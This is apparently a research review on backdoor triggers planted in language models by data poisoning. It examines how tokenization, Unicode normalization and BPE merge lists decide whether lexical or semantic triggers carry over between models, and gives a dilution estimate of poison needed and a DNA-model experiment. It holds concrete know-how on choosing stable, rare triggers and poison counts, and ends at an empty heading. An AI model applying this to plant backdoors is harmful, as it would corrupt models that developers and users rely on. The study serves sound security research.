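# Lexical and semantic backdoor triggers in language models with different tokenizers

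## Triggers, tokenizers and what it means for a backdoor to carry over

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a language model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The behavior itself is called the payload. The model works as its developer intended on all other input, so routine testing can easily miss the backdoor. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds texts to the training data that teach the link between trigger and payload, and the developer then trains the model as usual. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and passes on the finished model.

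Poisoned documents can enter during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, or during fine-tuning, a shorter stage on a smaller set of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that pretraining data come from the public web, which outsiders can alter. Since many developers draw on the same web, one poisoned document could reach several models. It would reach them in different forms because their tokenizers, the programs that turn text into numbered units, differ. A trigger that consists of a fixed string therefore becomes a different sequence of units for each model, while a trigger based on a topic depends much less on how any one word is split. This raises the question of which kind of trigger models from different developers would all recognize.

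### A worked example and two rates

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. Khilar trains a small open model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. The phrase is the trigger, and agreement with the user's suggestion is the payload. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Quito when the phrase is present and Lima otherwise.

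The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor brings it close to 100%. The false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears. Many papers instead report clean accuracy, which is defined differently from paper to paper. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the payload is a switch from English to German, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch. The false activation rate is therefore 100% minus clean accuracy. Khilar's clean accuracy, about 88%, is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, and some of the other 12% may be mistakes unrelated to the backdoor.

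How specific a backdoor appears depends on which untriggered inputs it is tested on. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse any request containing the rare string "tq", then tested them with six other two-letter strings as controls. One group of models refused 99.5% of requests ending in "tq" and 0.3% of requests with nothing added, but also 99.0% of requests ending in a control string. These models had learned something closer to "a stray pair of letters at the end" than to "tq". Sumit and colleagues therefore report selectivity, the refusal rate on the exact trigger minus the average rate on the controls, which here is 0.995 − 0.990 = 0.005. Souly and colleagues address the same problem with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a similar but distinct string on which the payload does not appear.

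When a trigger is a topic or a style, even deciding which test inputs contain it is difficult. Comparing characters can't show whether a prompt is "about politics", so a person or a classifier has to sort the inputs, and both rates depend on the criterion they use.

### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of whole numbers. Each number stands for one token, usually a word or a piece of a word, and the model looks up a learned vector for it. Khilar's phrase becomes four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Another tokenizer could split the same phrase into three tokens, or seven. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with the word "dogs". A tokenizer that splits it into "dog" and "s" lets a model reuse what it has learned about "dog", whereas if "dogs" is a single token, one vector represents both the animal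 and the plural.

Two tokenizers can give the same token different numbers. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examines the tokenizers of three recent models. All three contain the same 256 single-byte tokens, but Qwen3.8 numbers them from 0 to 255 and MiniCPM5-2B from 22 to 277. Token numbers alone therefore don't let one model use an association that another has learned.

Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline* describes tokenization as a series of steps, beginning with normalization. This step rewrites characters, for instance by lowercasing them or removing accents, so that "Héllò hôw are ü?" becomes "Hello how are u?". It can also change how characters are encoded in Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to the characters of the world's scripts. Unicode allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The normalization form NFC joins the two parts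 and NFD separates them, while NFKC joins them and also replaces variants such as a superscript 2 with the plain character. Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten apply no Unicode normalization, Qwen-3 and Aya use NFC, XGLM uses NFKC and TokenMonster uses NFD. Two strings that look identical on a screen can therefore become the same tokens in one model and different tokens in another.

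The next step, pre-splitting, cuts the text into coarse chunks, typically at spaces and punctuation. No token can cross the boundary between two chunks (*TokEval*, 2026), so a tokenizer that cuts at spaces will never have a single token for "New York", however often the name occurs. Tokenizers also split numbers differently. GPT-4's rules cut "1337" into "133" and "7", while Qwen-3 makes every digit a separate token. Most of the tokenizers in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026), including those of DeepSeek-3.2, GPT-OSS and Llama-4, use pattern-matching rules for pre-splitting. Gemma-3 uses a rule based on spaces, and CodeLlama does not pre-split.

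An algorithm then divides each chunk into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The most common is byte-pair encoding (BPE), adapted from a file-compression method. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair that occurs most often next to each other in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. The result is an ordered list of merges. Suppose the list begins with e+r, l+e, d+g, le+dg and ledg+er. Applying these five merges in order to the letters of "ledger" produces the whole word as one token. A tokenizer whose list stops after the third merge splits the word into "le", "dg" and "er". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a given BPE tokenizer splits a given string in only one way, because it always applies the merges in the same order.

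WordPiece, which Google used in BERT, also builds a vocabulary of word pieces, but it divides new text differently. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, it greedily tries long pieces first and splits a word only when the whole word is not in the vocabulary. A unigram tokenizer gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability and divides a string into the pieces t₁ to tₙ with the highest product of probabilities, p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ). The division also depends on the text used to build the vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the typing error "teh", which may well have its own token in a vocabulary built from web pages but probably not in one built from edited prose.

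Some strings contain characters that a tokenizer's vocabulary lacks. Older tokenizers replace every such character with the same unknown token, so decoding cannot recover the original. In Hugging Face's example, a BERT-style tokenizer does this to the emoji in "Welcome to the 🤗 Tokenizers library." Byte fallback avoids this loss. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any string, though sometimes with many tokens. Eleven of the 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* have some form of byte fallback, and ByT5 always works with bytes. Only mBERT has an unknown token, and TokenMonster skips characters it doesn't know. Most current tokenizers therefore preserve unusual strings, but the way they split them varies from model to model.

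### What a model must detect

The earliest triggers in language models were short strings such as "cf" that almost never occur in normal text. Triggers are now much more varied. Lyu's dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), illustrates attacks with the rare string "tq" and with everyday words such as "completely". *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests the styles of the Bible and of Shakespeare as triggers.

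A lexical trigger is defined by particular characters or words, while a semantic trigger is a topic, style or concept that many wordings can express. Fendley and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between concrete triggers, which are fixed operations on a string such as inserting a word, and meta-triggers, which a text satisfies by meeting a more general condition. Triggers within each group differ considerably in what they require of the model.

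| Kind of trigger | Example | What a model must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string (lexical) | "tq" | One short token sequence that hardly occurs anywhere else |
| Ordinary string (lexical) | "completely"; a company name in a file path | A familiar token sequence, and sometimes the setting in which it stands |
| Named entity (lexical or semantic) | A particular politician | One name, or every expression that refers to the same person |
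| Topic (semantic) | Political issues | A subject that texts share even when they have few words in common |
| Style or language (semantic) | Biblical prose; a question in Italian | Many small choices of word, spelling and word order, whatever the subject |
| Abstract concept (semantic) | Any story in which someone breaks a promise | A relation between parts of the text that requires no particular word or subject |

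A named entity can be either a lexical or a semantic trigger. If a model produces the payload only when a politician's surname appears, the trigger is lexical. If it also does so for a nickname, or for a description of the office the person holds, the trigger is semantic. Researchers cannot tell which it is from the poisoned documents alone, since a surname that appears in all of them is consistent with both. The controls of Sumit and colleagues raise the same doubt about rare strings. A model may respond to something other than the trigger the experimenter intended, and only tests on inputs near the trigger's boundary can reveal this.

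Some backdoors activate only when several features occur together. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that requires separate strings in different parts of the prompt, and another, for chat models, that depends on a scenario spread over several turns.

### The same words for different things

Trigger labels vary between studies, and "syntactic" is the most confusing one. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call a backdoor syntactically triggered when specific tokens set it off, which makes it lexical. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, such as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase ("When the rain stopped, the children went out"). Because countless sentences can fit that pattern without sharing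 a content word, structural triggers belong with the semantic ones, close to style, even though they have little to do with meaning. Applying a result about "syntactic triggers" from the first paper to the other two, or the reverse, would therefore confuse lexical triggers with structural ones.

"Semantic" is also used in more than one sense. Das and colleagues use it for prompts about a chosen politician or company, whatever the wording. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses it for a phrase that suits the subject of the prompt and blends into it. An inserted phrase is still lexical, however natural it sounds. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports an older classification into character, word, sentence and style levels. In that classification, too, a fixed sentence can seem closer to a style than it is.

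Chen and colleagues call backdoors that depend on topic, style or sentence structure "triggerless". These backdoors do have triggers, but the triggers are not inserted strings. *Lethe* classes Virtual Prompt Injection, which ties a payload to a topic, as triggerless, while Das and colleagues treat it as the leading example of a semantic trigger. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the input unchanged and rely on a property it already has.

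### Three questions about carrying over

"Transfer" is also ambiguous. It can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Models from different developers may not all learn the same backdoor from a single set of poisoned documents. Each developer filters the documents, splits them with its own tokenizer and combines them with other data, so they make up a different share of each training mixture. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require changing only the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues, for other purposes, trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and sources of training text, but each with a different tokenizer. However, every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which amounts to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the Gemma-2 tokenizer. In a poisoning experiment with the same design, one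 model could be trained on several times as many poisoned documents as another, unless the experimenter fixed their number.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) studies poisoned text that plants a behavior indirectly during pretraining. Its method assumes that the attacker knows the target model's tokenizer, and the paper states that transfer to other tokenizers is not guaranteed. This caveat applies most directly to text computed for a specific model. A document that simply shows the trigger next to the payload does not depend on a tokenizer in the same way.

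Two models can both reach a 95% attack success rate on the exact trigger and still respond differently to a misspelling, a paraphrase or a new position in the prompt. To detect such differences, a researcher has to give both models the same inputs, including near misses, and compare their responses to each one. The tokenizer need not be the cause of a mismatch. Sumit and colleagues found Gemma models that responded to "tq" anywhere in a request, while smaller models from the same family, trained on their outputs, responded only when it came at the end.

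Researchers usually use distillation to study whether a trained backdoor passes from one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the student's training data also contain the trigger, it is hard to tell whether the student inherited the backdoor from the teacher or learned it from the data. Sumit and colleagues placed the trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts and, as a check, trained further students on the same prompts without a teacher. In two of three model families, these students learned an appended trigger almost as well as those with a teacher, so most of the apparent inheritance was ordinary data poisoning. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) isolates the teacher's role more strictly by training students on a teacher's answers to general instructions, or on number sequences the teacher produces,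 neither of which directly teaches the payload.

Tokenizers also affect how a student can learn from its teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers whatever tokenizer it has, because it can tokenize the text itself. It can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, but only where the two vocabularies correspond. Sumit and colleagues ran into this limit even within the Gemma family. The teacher's vocabulary was slightly larger than the student's, so they had to restrict the comparison to shared tokens.

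## What tokenization predicts for each kind of trigger

A lexical trigger can work in models with different tokenizers, even if one model receives the string as two tokens and another receives it as five. When a developer trains a model on a poisoned document, the model's own tokenizer splits the trigger, and the same tokenizer splits it again when a user types it. Each model can therefore learn to link the payload to its own token sequence for the trigger. The backdoor then depends on the tokenizer splitting the trigger the same way in use as in training.

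### One string under two merge lists

A toy example shows when the two match. It uses the invented string "narvok" and two BPE tokenizers with only a few merges each. A BPE encoding depends only on the list of merges, as *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026) notes, so readers can work out the splits by hand. The symbol ␣ stands for a space, which both tokenizers keep in the same chunk as the word after it.

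- Tokenizer A: a+r, ␣+n, o+k, v+ok, n+ar
- Tokenizer B: e+n, n+a, r+v, o+k

Tokenizer A starts from the six letters of "narvok" and first joins "a" and "r". It skips the second merge because there is no space. It then builds "ok", "vok" and finally "nar", which leaves two tokens, "nar" and "vok". Tokenizer B skips its first merge and ends with three tokens, "na", "rv" and "ok".

If a space comes before the string, tokenizer A applies the merge ␣+n before n+ar, so the "n" joins the space and can't form "nar". Tokenizer B has no merge for spaces, so it leaves the space as a separate token. If an "e" comes before the string instead, only tokenizer B's split changes.

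| Text | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| narvok | nar, vok | na, rv, ok |
| ␣narvok | ␣n, ar, vok | ␣, na, rv, ok |
| enarvok | e, nar, vok | en, a, rv, ok |

The two tokenizers produce different splits in every row, which does no harm. A split that changes between rows of the same column can cause problems, because one model may then receive the same trigger as two different token sequences.

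### Split stability

A string's split stability under a tokenizer is the share of its occurrences that give the most common token sequence, where the sequence includes every token that contains at least one of the string's characters. Suppose "narvok" occurs 100 times, 70 after a space, 20 at the beginning of a line and 10 directly after an "e". Tokenizer A gives "␣n, ar, vok" in the 70 cases after a space and "nar, vok" in the other 30, so the stability is 70%. Tokenizer B gives "na, rv, ok" in 90 cases, so the stability is 90%.

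High stability in both the training documents and users' prompts is not enough, because the most common split may differ between the two sets. For example, "narvok" might always follow a space in the poisoned documents but always come at the start of users' prompts. Under tokenizer A, stability would be 100% in each set, but the split from training would never occur in users' prompts. Tokenizer B would produce the same three tokens in both sets. Two models trained on the same documents could therefore respond differently to the same prompt, even if they had learned the backdoor equally well.

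Real tokenizers show the same boundary effects. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* gives the example of " tokenization", which splits into " token" and "ization", with the space inside the first token. Hugging Face notes in its code for the Qwen2 tokenizer that a word is encoded differently at the beginning of a sentence, where no space precedes it. The letters that follow a string matter too. With the 200,000-token BPE vocabulary in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization", while "tokens" is a single token, so the string "token" is a separate token only in the longer word.

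Pre-splitting limits how far these effects reach. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that where tokens cannot cross whitespace, a word with spaces around it always gets the same tokens, whatever the rest of the sentence. But *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) lets the algorithm merge two complete chunks into a "superword" such as " of the", so a neighboring word can change how a trigger splits. Chinese and Japanese raise a similar problem because they do not put spaces between words. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) mentions that whitespace boundaries may leave more room for compression in such languages. More of the surrounding characters can probably also influence how a given string splits.

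The software can also matter. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, formally define how two widely used programs, SentencePiece and Hugging Face's tokenizers, apply merges. Whether the two produce the same tokens depends on how the merge rules were constructed. A developer who trained a model with one program and ran it with the other would have to check that they agree on that model's merge list.

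Even when the split changes, the model may still recognize the string. Each gap between neighboring characters either is a token boundary or isn't, so a string of L characters has at most 2^(L−1) splits, or 32 for "narvok". The split the tokenizer produces is called canonical, and all others are non-canonical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines a model as tokenization-invariant if it gives the same output for every token sequence that decodes to the same text. *Broken Tokens?* found that models' performance on ordinary tasks was robust to different splits, though the title of the 2026 paper indicates that this robustness is uneven across languages.

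This tolerance may not extend to a planted trigger. During training, a model sees the pieces of common words in many combinations, which probably helps it recognize those words from unusual splits. An invented string lacks this variety if it appears only in a few hundred poisoned documents, always with the same split. A researcher could measure the difference by applying the method in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) to the trigger alone. The method re-splits each token with a chosen probability and leaves control markers untouched. The results would show how quickly the attack success rate falls as the split departs from the one used in training.

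### When different strings become the same tokens

A stable split is of little use if ordinary text produces the same tokens. Normalization can cause this before splitting begins. The Unicode Consortium's *Halfwidth and Fullwidth Forms* (2024) lists U+FF61, a narrow Japanese full stop, as a compatibility variant of U+3002, the usual full stop in Chinese and Japanese. According to the Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), NFC keeps compatibility variants distinct and NFKC replaces them, so U+FF61 stays as it is under NFC and becomes U+3002 under NFKC.

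Suppose a backdoor's trigger is U+FF61, the rare halfwidth form of the ideographic full stop. A model with Qwen-3's tokenizer, which applies NFC, could learn to tell it from the common form. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, which converts the rare form to the common one, so every sentence with an ordinary ideographic full stop would contain the trigger. Even with 100% split stability, the backdoor would fail if the payload appeared almost never or everywhere. The outcome may depend on whether a developer changed a default setting. SentencePiece applies a variant of NFKC unless the developer selects another rule, and the "identity" option turns normalization off.

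Normalization can also make a trigger more stable, because it gives variant encodings of the same text a single form. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, NFKD turns a single character for the joined letters "fi" into a plain "f" and "i". The four Unicode normalization forms don't change ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation), so they leave a trigger such as "tq" as it is, although a tokenizer that lowercases text would still turn "TQ" into "tq".

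Normalization also has a boundary effect. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized. Under NFC, an "a" followed by a combining circumflex becomes "â". If a trigger began with such an accent, its first character would fuse with the letter before it.

Unknown tokens erase distinctions in a different way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*. They trained a BERT classifier to detect toxic comments, but in 3% of the training texts they replaced letters with look-alikes from other scripts and labeled the texts harmless. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin "e" but has a different code. The attack success rate was 83.70% with one letter replaced at the front of a comment and 99.45% with four. They also measured AUC, which is how well a classifier ranks toxic comments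 above harmless ones. On ordinary comments it was about 95%, roughly the same as without the backdoor.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to BERT's tokenizer, which could not match the altered pieces to its vocabulary and replaced them with the unknown token. The classifier then learned to associate that token with the label "harmless". All unmatched text becomes the same token, so the trigger was in effect the unknown token, whichever letters Li and colleagues had replaced. A high AUC on ordinary comments does not rule out false activations on unfamiliar symbols, since few of those comments may contain such symbols.

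This failure has become less relevant because most current tokenizers can fall back on bytes. The Latin and Cyrillic letters have different bytes, so such a tokenizer distinguishes them. A model could still learn a backdoor from the altered spelling, but it would link the payload to particular characters instead of a token that stands for all unknown text.

### When tokens change on the way through text

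Unlike the triggers so far, which started out as text, a trigger that starts out as a sequence of tokens may change when someone decodes it into text and encodes that text again. *FragToken* (2026) defines a token sequence z as non-canonical when z ≠ E(D(z)), where D decodes tokens into text and E encodes text into tokens. In the toy example, tokenizer A can decode the three tokens "n", "ar" and "vok" into "narvok", but it encodes "narvok" as "nar" and "vok".

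Language models can produce non-canonical token sequences themselves, because they choose one token at a time and nothing in that process enforces the tokenizer's merge rules. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that under BPE, unigram and WordPiece tokenizers, a sequence that has become non-canonical stays so, whatever tokens follow. Long outputs are therefore more likely to be non-canonical. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the canonical form, an output of 1,000 tokens would have a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%, chance of being non-canonical, and an output of 10,000 tokens about 63%. The theorem applies to the output as a whole, so the few tokens that spell a trigger within it may still be the canonical ones.

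This matters for methods that work on tokens directly, but not for ordinary poisoned documents, where the tokenizer encodes the trigger from text both in training and in use. *Winter Soldier* uses random tokens from the vocabulary as secret prompts and reports that decoding and re-encoding them often gave a different sequence. The experimenters therefore decoded and re-encoded each secret prompt once before using it. One round is enough for the same tokenizer, because the text no longer changes. A different tokenizer would split that text into a sequence that nobody had optimized for, which helps explain why the paper does not guarantee transfer.

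Distillation can also cause a mismatch between the tokens a model sees in training and those it sees in use. A teacher might generate "narvok" as "n", "ar" and "vok", even though the tokenizer splits the typed string into "nar" and "vok". A student with the same tokenizer sees the two-token split if it is trained on the teacher's answers as text, but the three-token split if it is trained on the raw tokens. The student trained on text will probably respond to the trigger more reliably when users type it, because it was trained on the same split.

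### How natural occurrences dilute a trigger

A trigger can have a perfectly stable and distinct split and still fail if the same tokens are common in clean text. A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Suppose that the trigger occurs n times in poisoned documents, always followed by the payload, and m times in natural ones, never followed by it. Let p be the probability that the model gives the payload when it has no information except the trigger. Training minimizes the loss

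−n log p − m log(1 − p).

At the minimum, n/p = m/(1 − p), so p = n/(n + m). A model with this probability is calibrated, meaning it predicts the payload as often as the payload followed the trigger in the training data.

Take n = 250, the number of poisoned documents in some of the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

| Natural occurrences (m) | Estimated payload probability |
|---|---|
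| 10 | 96% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

If the model samples its output in proportion to these probabilities, p is also the attack success rate. If it always picks the more likely of two continuations, the rate jumps from 0% to 100% as n passes m.

The estimate also quantifies the failures above. With U+FF61 as the trigger and no normalization, m is the count of a rare character. Under NFKC, m counts every full stop in the corpus's Chinese and Japanese text, and p falls to nearly zero. For an unknown token, m includes every other piece of text that the tokenizer could not match.

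An unstable split has a milder effect. If the 250 poisoned and 10 natural occurrences both divide 70 to 30 between two splits, the first split has 175 poisoned and 7 natural occurrences and the second has 75 and 3. The ratio is unchanged, so p is still 96% for both, but the model has to learn each link from fewer examples. The formula doesn't account for the number of examples. It gives p = 100% for a single poisoned document with no natural occurrences, though one document is unlikely to teach a model anything reliable.

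Some evidence is consistent with the estimate. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four trigger words, with the share of poisoned film reviews held at 5%. The success rate rose notably from "strong", the most frequent word in the training data, through "powerful" and "capable" to "vigorous", the least frequent. But four words are a small sample, and they differ in more than frequency. A result from DNA models also fits the estimate. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a trigger whose last token was the third most frequent in the training data never activated in one of the two models.

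The simple estimate's most serious omission is context. A language model predicts what comes next from all the preceding text, so the relevant counts are of the trigger in a particular setting. Suppose a company name occurs a million times in clean text, but only 20 times in the kind of file path that appears in all 250 poisoned documents. The simple estimate puts the poisoned share of occurrences at 0.025%. Counting only occurrences in file paths gives 250/270, or 93%. For an ordinary-string trigger, the estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of several thousand, depending on how well the model distinguishes the settings. Context can also make the payload less likely. If the poisoned documents are web pages and users write chat messages, much of the model's input will resemble clean training text.

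The formula also leaves out similarity to the trigger. It treats the trigger as either present or absent, but some of the models that Sumit and colleagues trained to respond to "tq" responded to almost any stray pair of letters. For such a model, m should include natural occurrences of all the strings that trigger the response, and these could be far more numerous than occurrences of "tq" itself.

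The formula also leaves out the number of clean documents without the trigger. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe program code in words, suggests that this number may matter. Adding clean examples gives the model more updates unrelated to the backdoor, which could weaken it. However, the models in the same experiments still learned the trigger when only 0.09% of the training examples were poisoned, with success rates above 80% and a false activation rate below 0.1%.

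### Topics, styles and concepts

Semantic triggers depend much less on how any one word is split, because many words contribute to them. Suppose a toy model adds up evidence for the trigger as log-odds, starting from −5. In a political text, 20 words each add 0.5, which brings the total to +5 and the probability to 99.3%. If an unusual split makes one of those words unrecognizable, the total is +4.5 and the probability is still 98.9%. For a rare string, a single cue might add all 10 points. If the model fails to recognize it, the total stays at −5 and the probability is 0.7%. Real models do not add up evidence this simply, and the words of a text are not independent pieces of evidence, but the contrast should still hold.

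Clean documents on the same topic dilute a semantic trigger. If 1% of a pretraining corpus of one billion documents deals with politics, 10 million clean documents contain the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the estimated payload probability is 0.0025%, and raising it to 50% would take 10 million poisoned documents. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 clean examples with the same share of politics contains only 50 political ones, so 250 poisoned examples give an estimate of 250/300, or 83%. The estimate therefore predicts that the training stage matters much more for a broad topic than for a rare string, which appears in few clean documents at either stage.

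It also predicts greater differences between developers for topics than for rare strings. If a rare string occurs naturally 10 times in one developer's data and 20 times in another's, the estimates are 96% and 93%. If one fine-tuning set contains 50 political examples and another contains 500, the estimates are 83% and 33%. A filter that removes half of the poisoned documents would lower the first developer's estimate for the rare string from 96% to 93%, and the estimate for the topic in the smaller set from 83% to 71%. These differences come from frequency, so a topic that people rarely write about would behave like the rare string, and a common word would behave like the political topic.

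Context complicates predictions for semantic triggers even more than for lexical ones. Poisoned documents about politics will share other features, such as a format, a typical length or a few favorite phrases. The model may link the payload to this narrower, perhaps largely lexical, combination, which could be rare in clean text even though the topic is common. The backdoor would then work much better than the estimate predicts on prompts that resemble the poisoned documents, and worse on other political prompts.

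The study of film reviews also tested words that had not served as triggers in training, and paraphrases of the triggered text. The backdoor's success on these tests did not correlate significantly with the frequency of the original trigger word. This hints that the exact word and its wider meaning behave differently as triggers. A word's rarity may help a model remember that word without affecting how far the backdoor spreads to similar expressions.

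A semantic trigger has a vague boundary, so m is uncertain. A text about a tax cut is political, but one about how to fill in a tax return may not be. If a model draws the category broadly, more clean documents count against the payload, and the payload may also appear on inputs the attacker didn't intend. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* compared a fixed trigger, triggers generated from a grammar, and triggers written by a language model, which varied most. At the same share of poisoned examples, the fixed trigger usually had the highest success rate and the model-written ones the lowest. The paper hypothesizes that more varied triggers match clean inputs by accident more often. All three kinds were inserted into the input, however, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about topics as triggers.

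Experimenters sometimes cannot say what separates texts that activate a backdoor from texts that don't. Li and colleagues tested a second kind of trigger, in which any sentence from a particular text generator could activate the backdoor. They examined sentence length, word meaning, repetition and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. They ruled out word meaning as the decisive feature because the triggered texts could still contain toxic words, but left it to later work to identify what the classifier had detected. Another model trained on the same sentences might have learned a different feature.

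Such differences add up when several models must respond to the same trigger. If each of five models responds to 90% of political prompts, the share that activates the backdoor in all five can range from 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 50%, if no two models fail on the same prompt, to 90%, if they all fail on the same prompts. Failures should be easier to predict when the trigger is a fixed string. For example, a model whose tokenizer splits the string differently after a line break may fail to respond there every time but respond everywhere else.

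## Experiments that change the tokenizer or the model family

The closest thing to a direct test of how tokenizers affect a trigger uses DNA instead of text. *Poisoning the Genome* trained two models from scratch on long sequences of the four DNA letters A, C, G and T. One, a small version of Evo 2 with 100 million parameters, reads each letter as a separate token. The other, an 800-million-parameter model from the GENERator family, reads DNA in blocks of six letters. Its vocabulary consists of the 4⁶ = 4,096 possible blocks and 32 special tokens.

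The experimenters gave each model three triggers. Two occur in nature: the TATA box, a short sequence near the start of many genes, and the CTCF site, where a protein that helps organize DNA attaches. The third was a "nullomer", a string that appears nowhere in the training data. The payload for the two natural triggers was a run of about 1,000 A's, and the payload for the nullomer was a short sequence repeated many times.

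| Trigger | Attack success rate in Evo 2 (one letter per token) | Attack success rate in GENERator (six letters per token) |
|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 100% | No activation above noise |
| CTCF site | 100% | Above 95% |
| Nullomer | 100% | Above 95% |

The CTCF site and the nullomer also needed similar amounts of poison in both models. The success rate for the CTCF site passed 80% once poisoned samples made up about 0.6% of the training data in Evo 2 and 0.55% in GENERator. The nullomer reached the same rate at 0.69% and 0.80%. Its need for more poison is odd, since it has no natural occurrences to compete with. The payload may be the reason, because a repeating pattern is probably harder to learn than a run of A's. The experimenters placed most of the poison late in training, which they think favors the attack, so spreading it more evenly might require more.

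### Why the TATA box failed

GENERator's version of the TATA-box trigger is ACGCCTATATAT, which splits into the two tokens ACGCCT and ATATAT. The whole trigger is rare, but ATATAT is the third most frequent of all 4,096 six-letter blocks. It occurred about 31 million times in the training data, while the model saw only about 27,000 poisoned examples. According to the experimenters, GENERator predicts what follows the trigger mainly from ATATAT. Outside the poisoned examples, ATATAT is almost always followed by something other than the payload, most often another ATATAT.

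The model's probabilities fit this account. On prompts ending in the TATA box, the clean model gave the first payload token a median probability of about 0.14%, and the poisoned model gave it 0.21%. In the training data, the payload's first token follows ATATAT 0.16% of the time, so poisoning left the prediction close to the natural rate. With the other two triggers, the same probability rose from 0.05% or less to at least 99.8%.

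The experimenters also replaced one trigger token at a time in the clean model and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. They used KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Replacing ATATAT changed the prediction by 0.295, and replacing ACGCCT changed it by 0.107. Replacing the CTCF site's three tokens changed it by 0.113, 0.155 and 0.217, and replacing each of the nullomer's four tokens changed it by at least 0.64. The clean model therefore relied more heavily on the last token for the TATA box than for the other two triggers.

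Token frequency cannot be the whole explanation. If GENERator used only the last token, the dilution estimate would give a payload probability of 0.09% for the TATA box and only about 0.4% for the CTCF site and the nullomer. The latter two came close to 100%, so the model must have learned to use their earlier tokens as well. It could have done the same for the TATA box. The experimenters had removed natural occurrences of the full two-token trigger from the training data, so a model that used both tokens would have had no conflicting examples to learn from.

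Why GENERator didn't do this is only partly understood. The replacement test shows which tokens mattered before poisoning, but a poisoned model may learn to rely on others. The TATA box also had only two tokens, while the triggers that worked had three and four, so the number of tokens may matter as well as their frequency. One failed trigger isn't enough to separate these two effects.

### Shifted and damaged triggers

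GENERator splits sequences into fixed blocks of six, so a trigger's tokens depend on its position. Adding one G before ACGCCTATATAT changes the blocks to GACGCC, TATATA and one that begins with the final T, none of which is a token from the original trigger. The experimenters avoided this problem by starting every trigger at a block boundary in both training and testing. If triggers began at random positions in users' sequences, only about one in six would have the split the model learned. GENERator's success rates above 95% therefore apply to aligned triggers. Evo 2 doesn't have this restriction because it splits a trigger the same way at every position.

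The experimenters also tested triggers with randomly changed letters.

| Trigger and change | Evo 2 | GENERator |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF site, one letter changed | 40% | 54% |
| CTCF site, two letters changed | 8% | 27% |
| Nullomer, one letter changed | 26% | 86% |
| Nullomer, two letters changed | 0% | 49% |

GENERator does better partly because one changed letter turns only one block into a completely different token, which leaves three of the nullomer's four tokens intact. GENERator also seems to have learned from the data which blocks resemble each other, since a token's number carries no information about its letters. When the experimenters changed two letters, both were in the same block, so there was still only one wrong token. If the model had treated all wrong tokens alike, the second change should have made no difference, but the rate for the nullomer fell from 86% to 49%.

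### How far DNA can stand in for language

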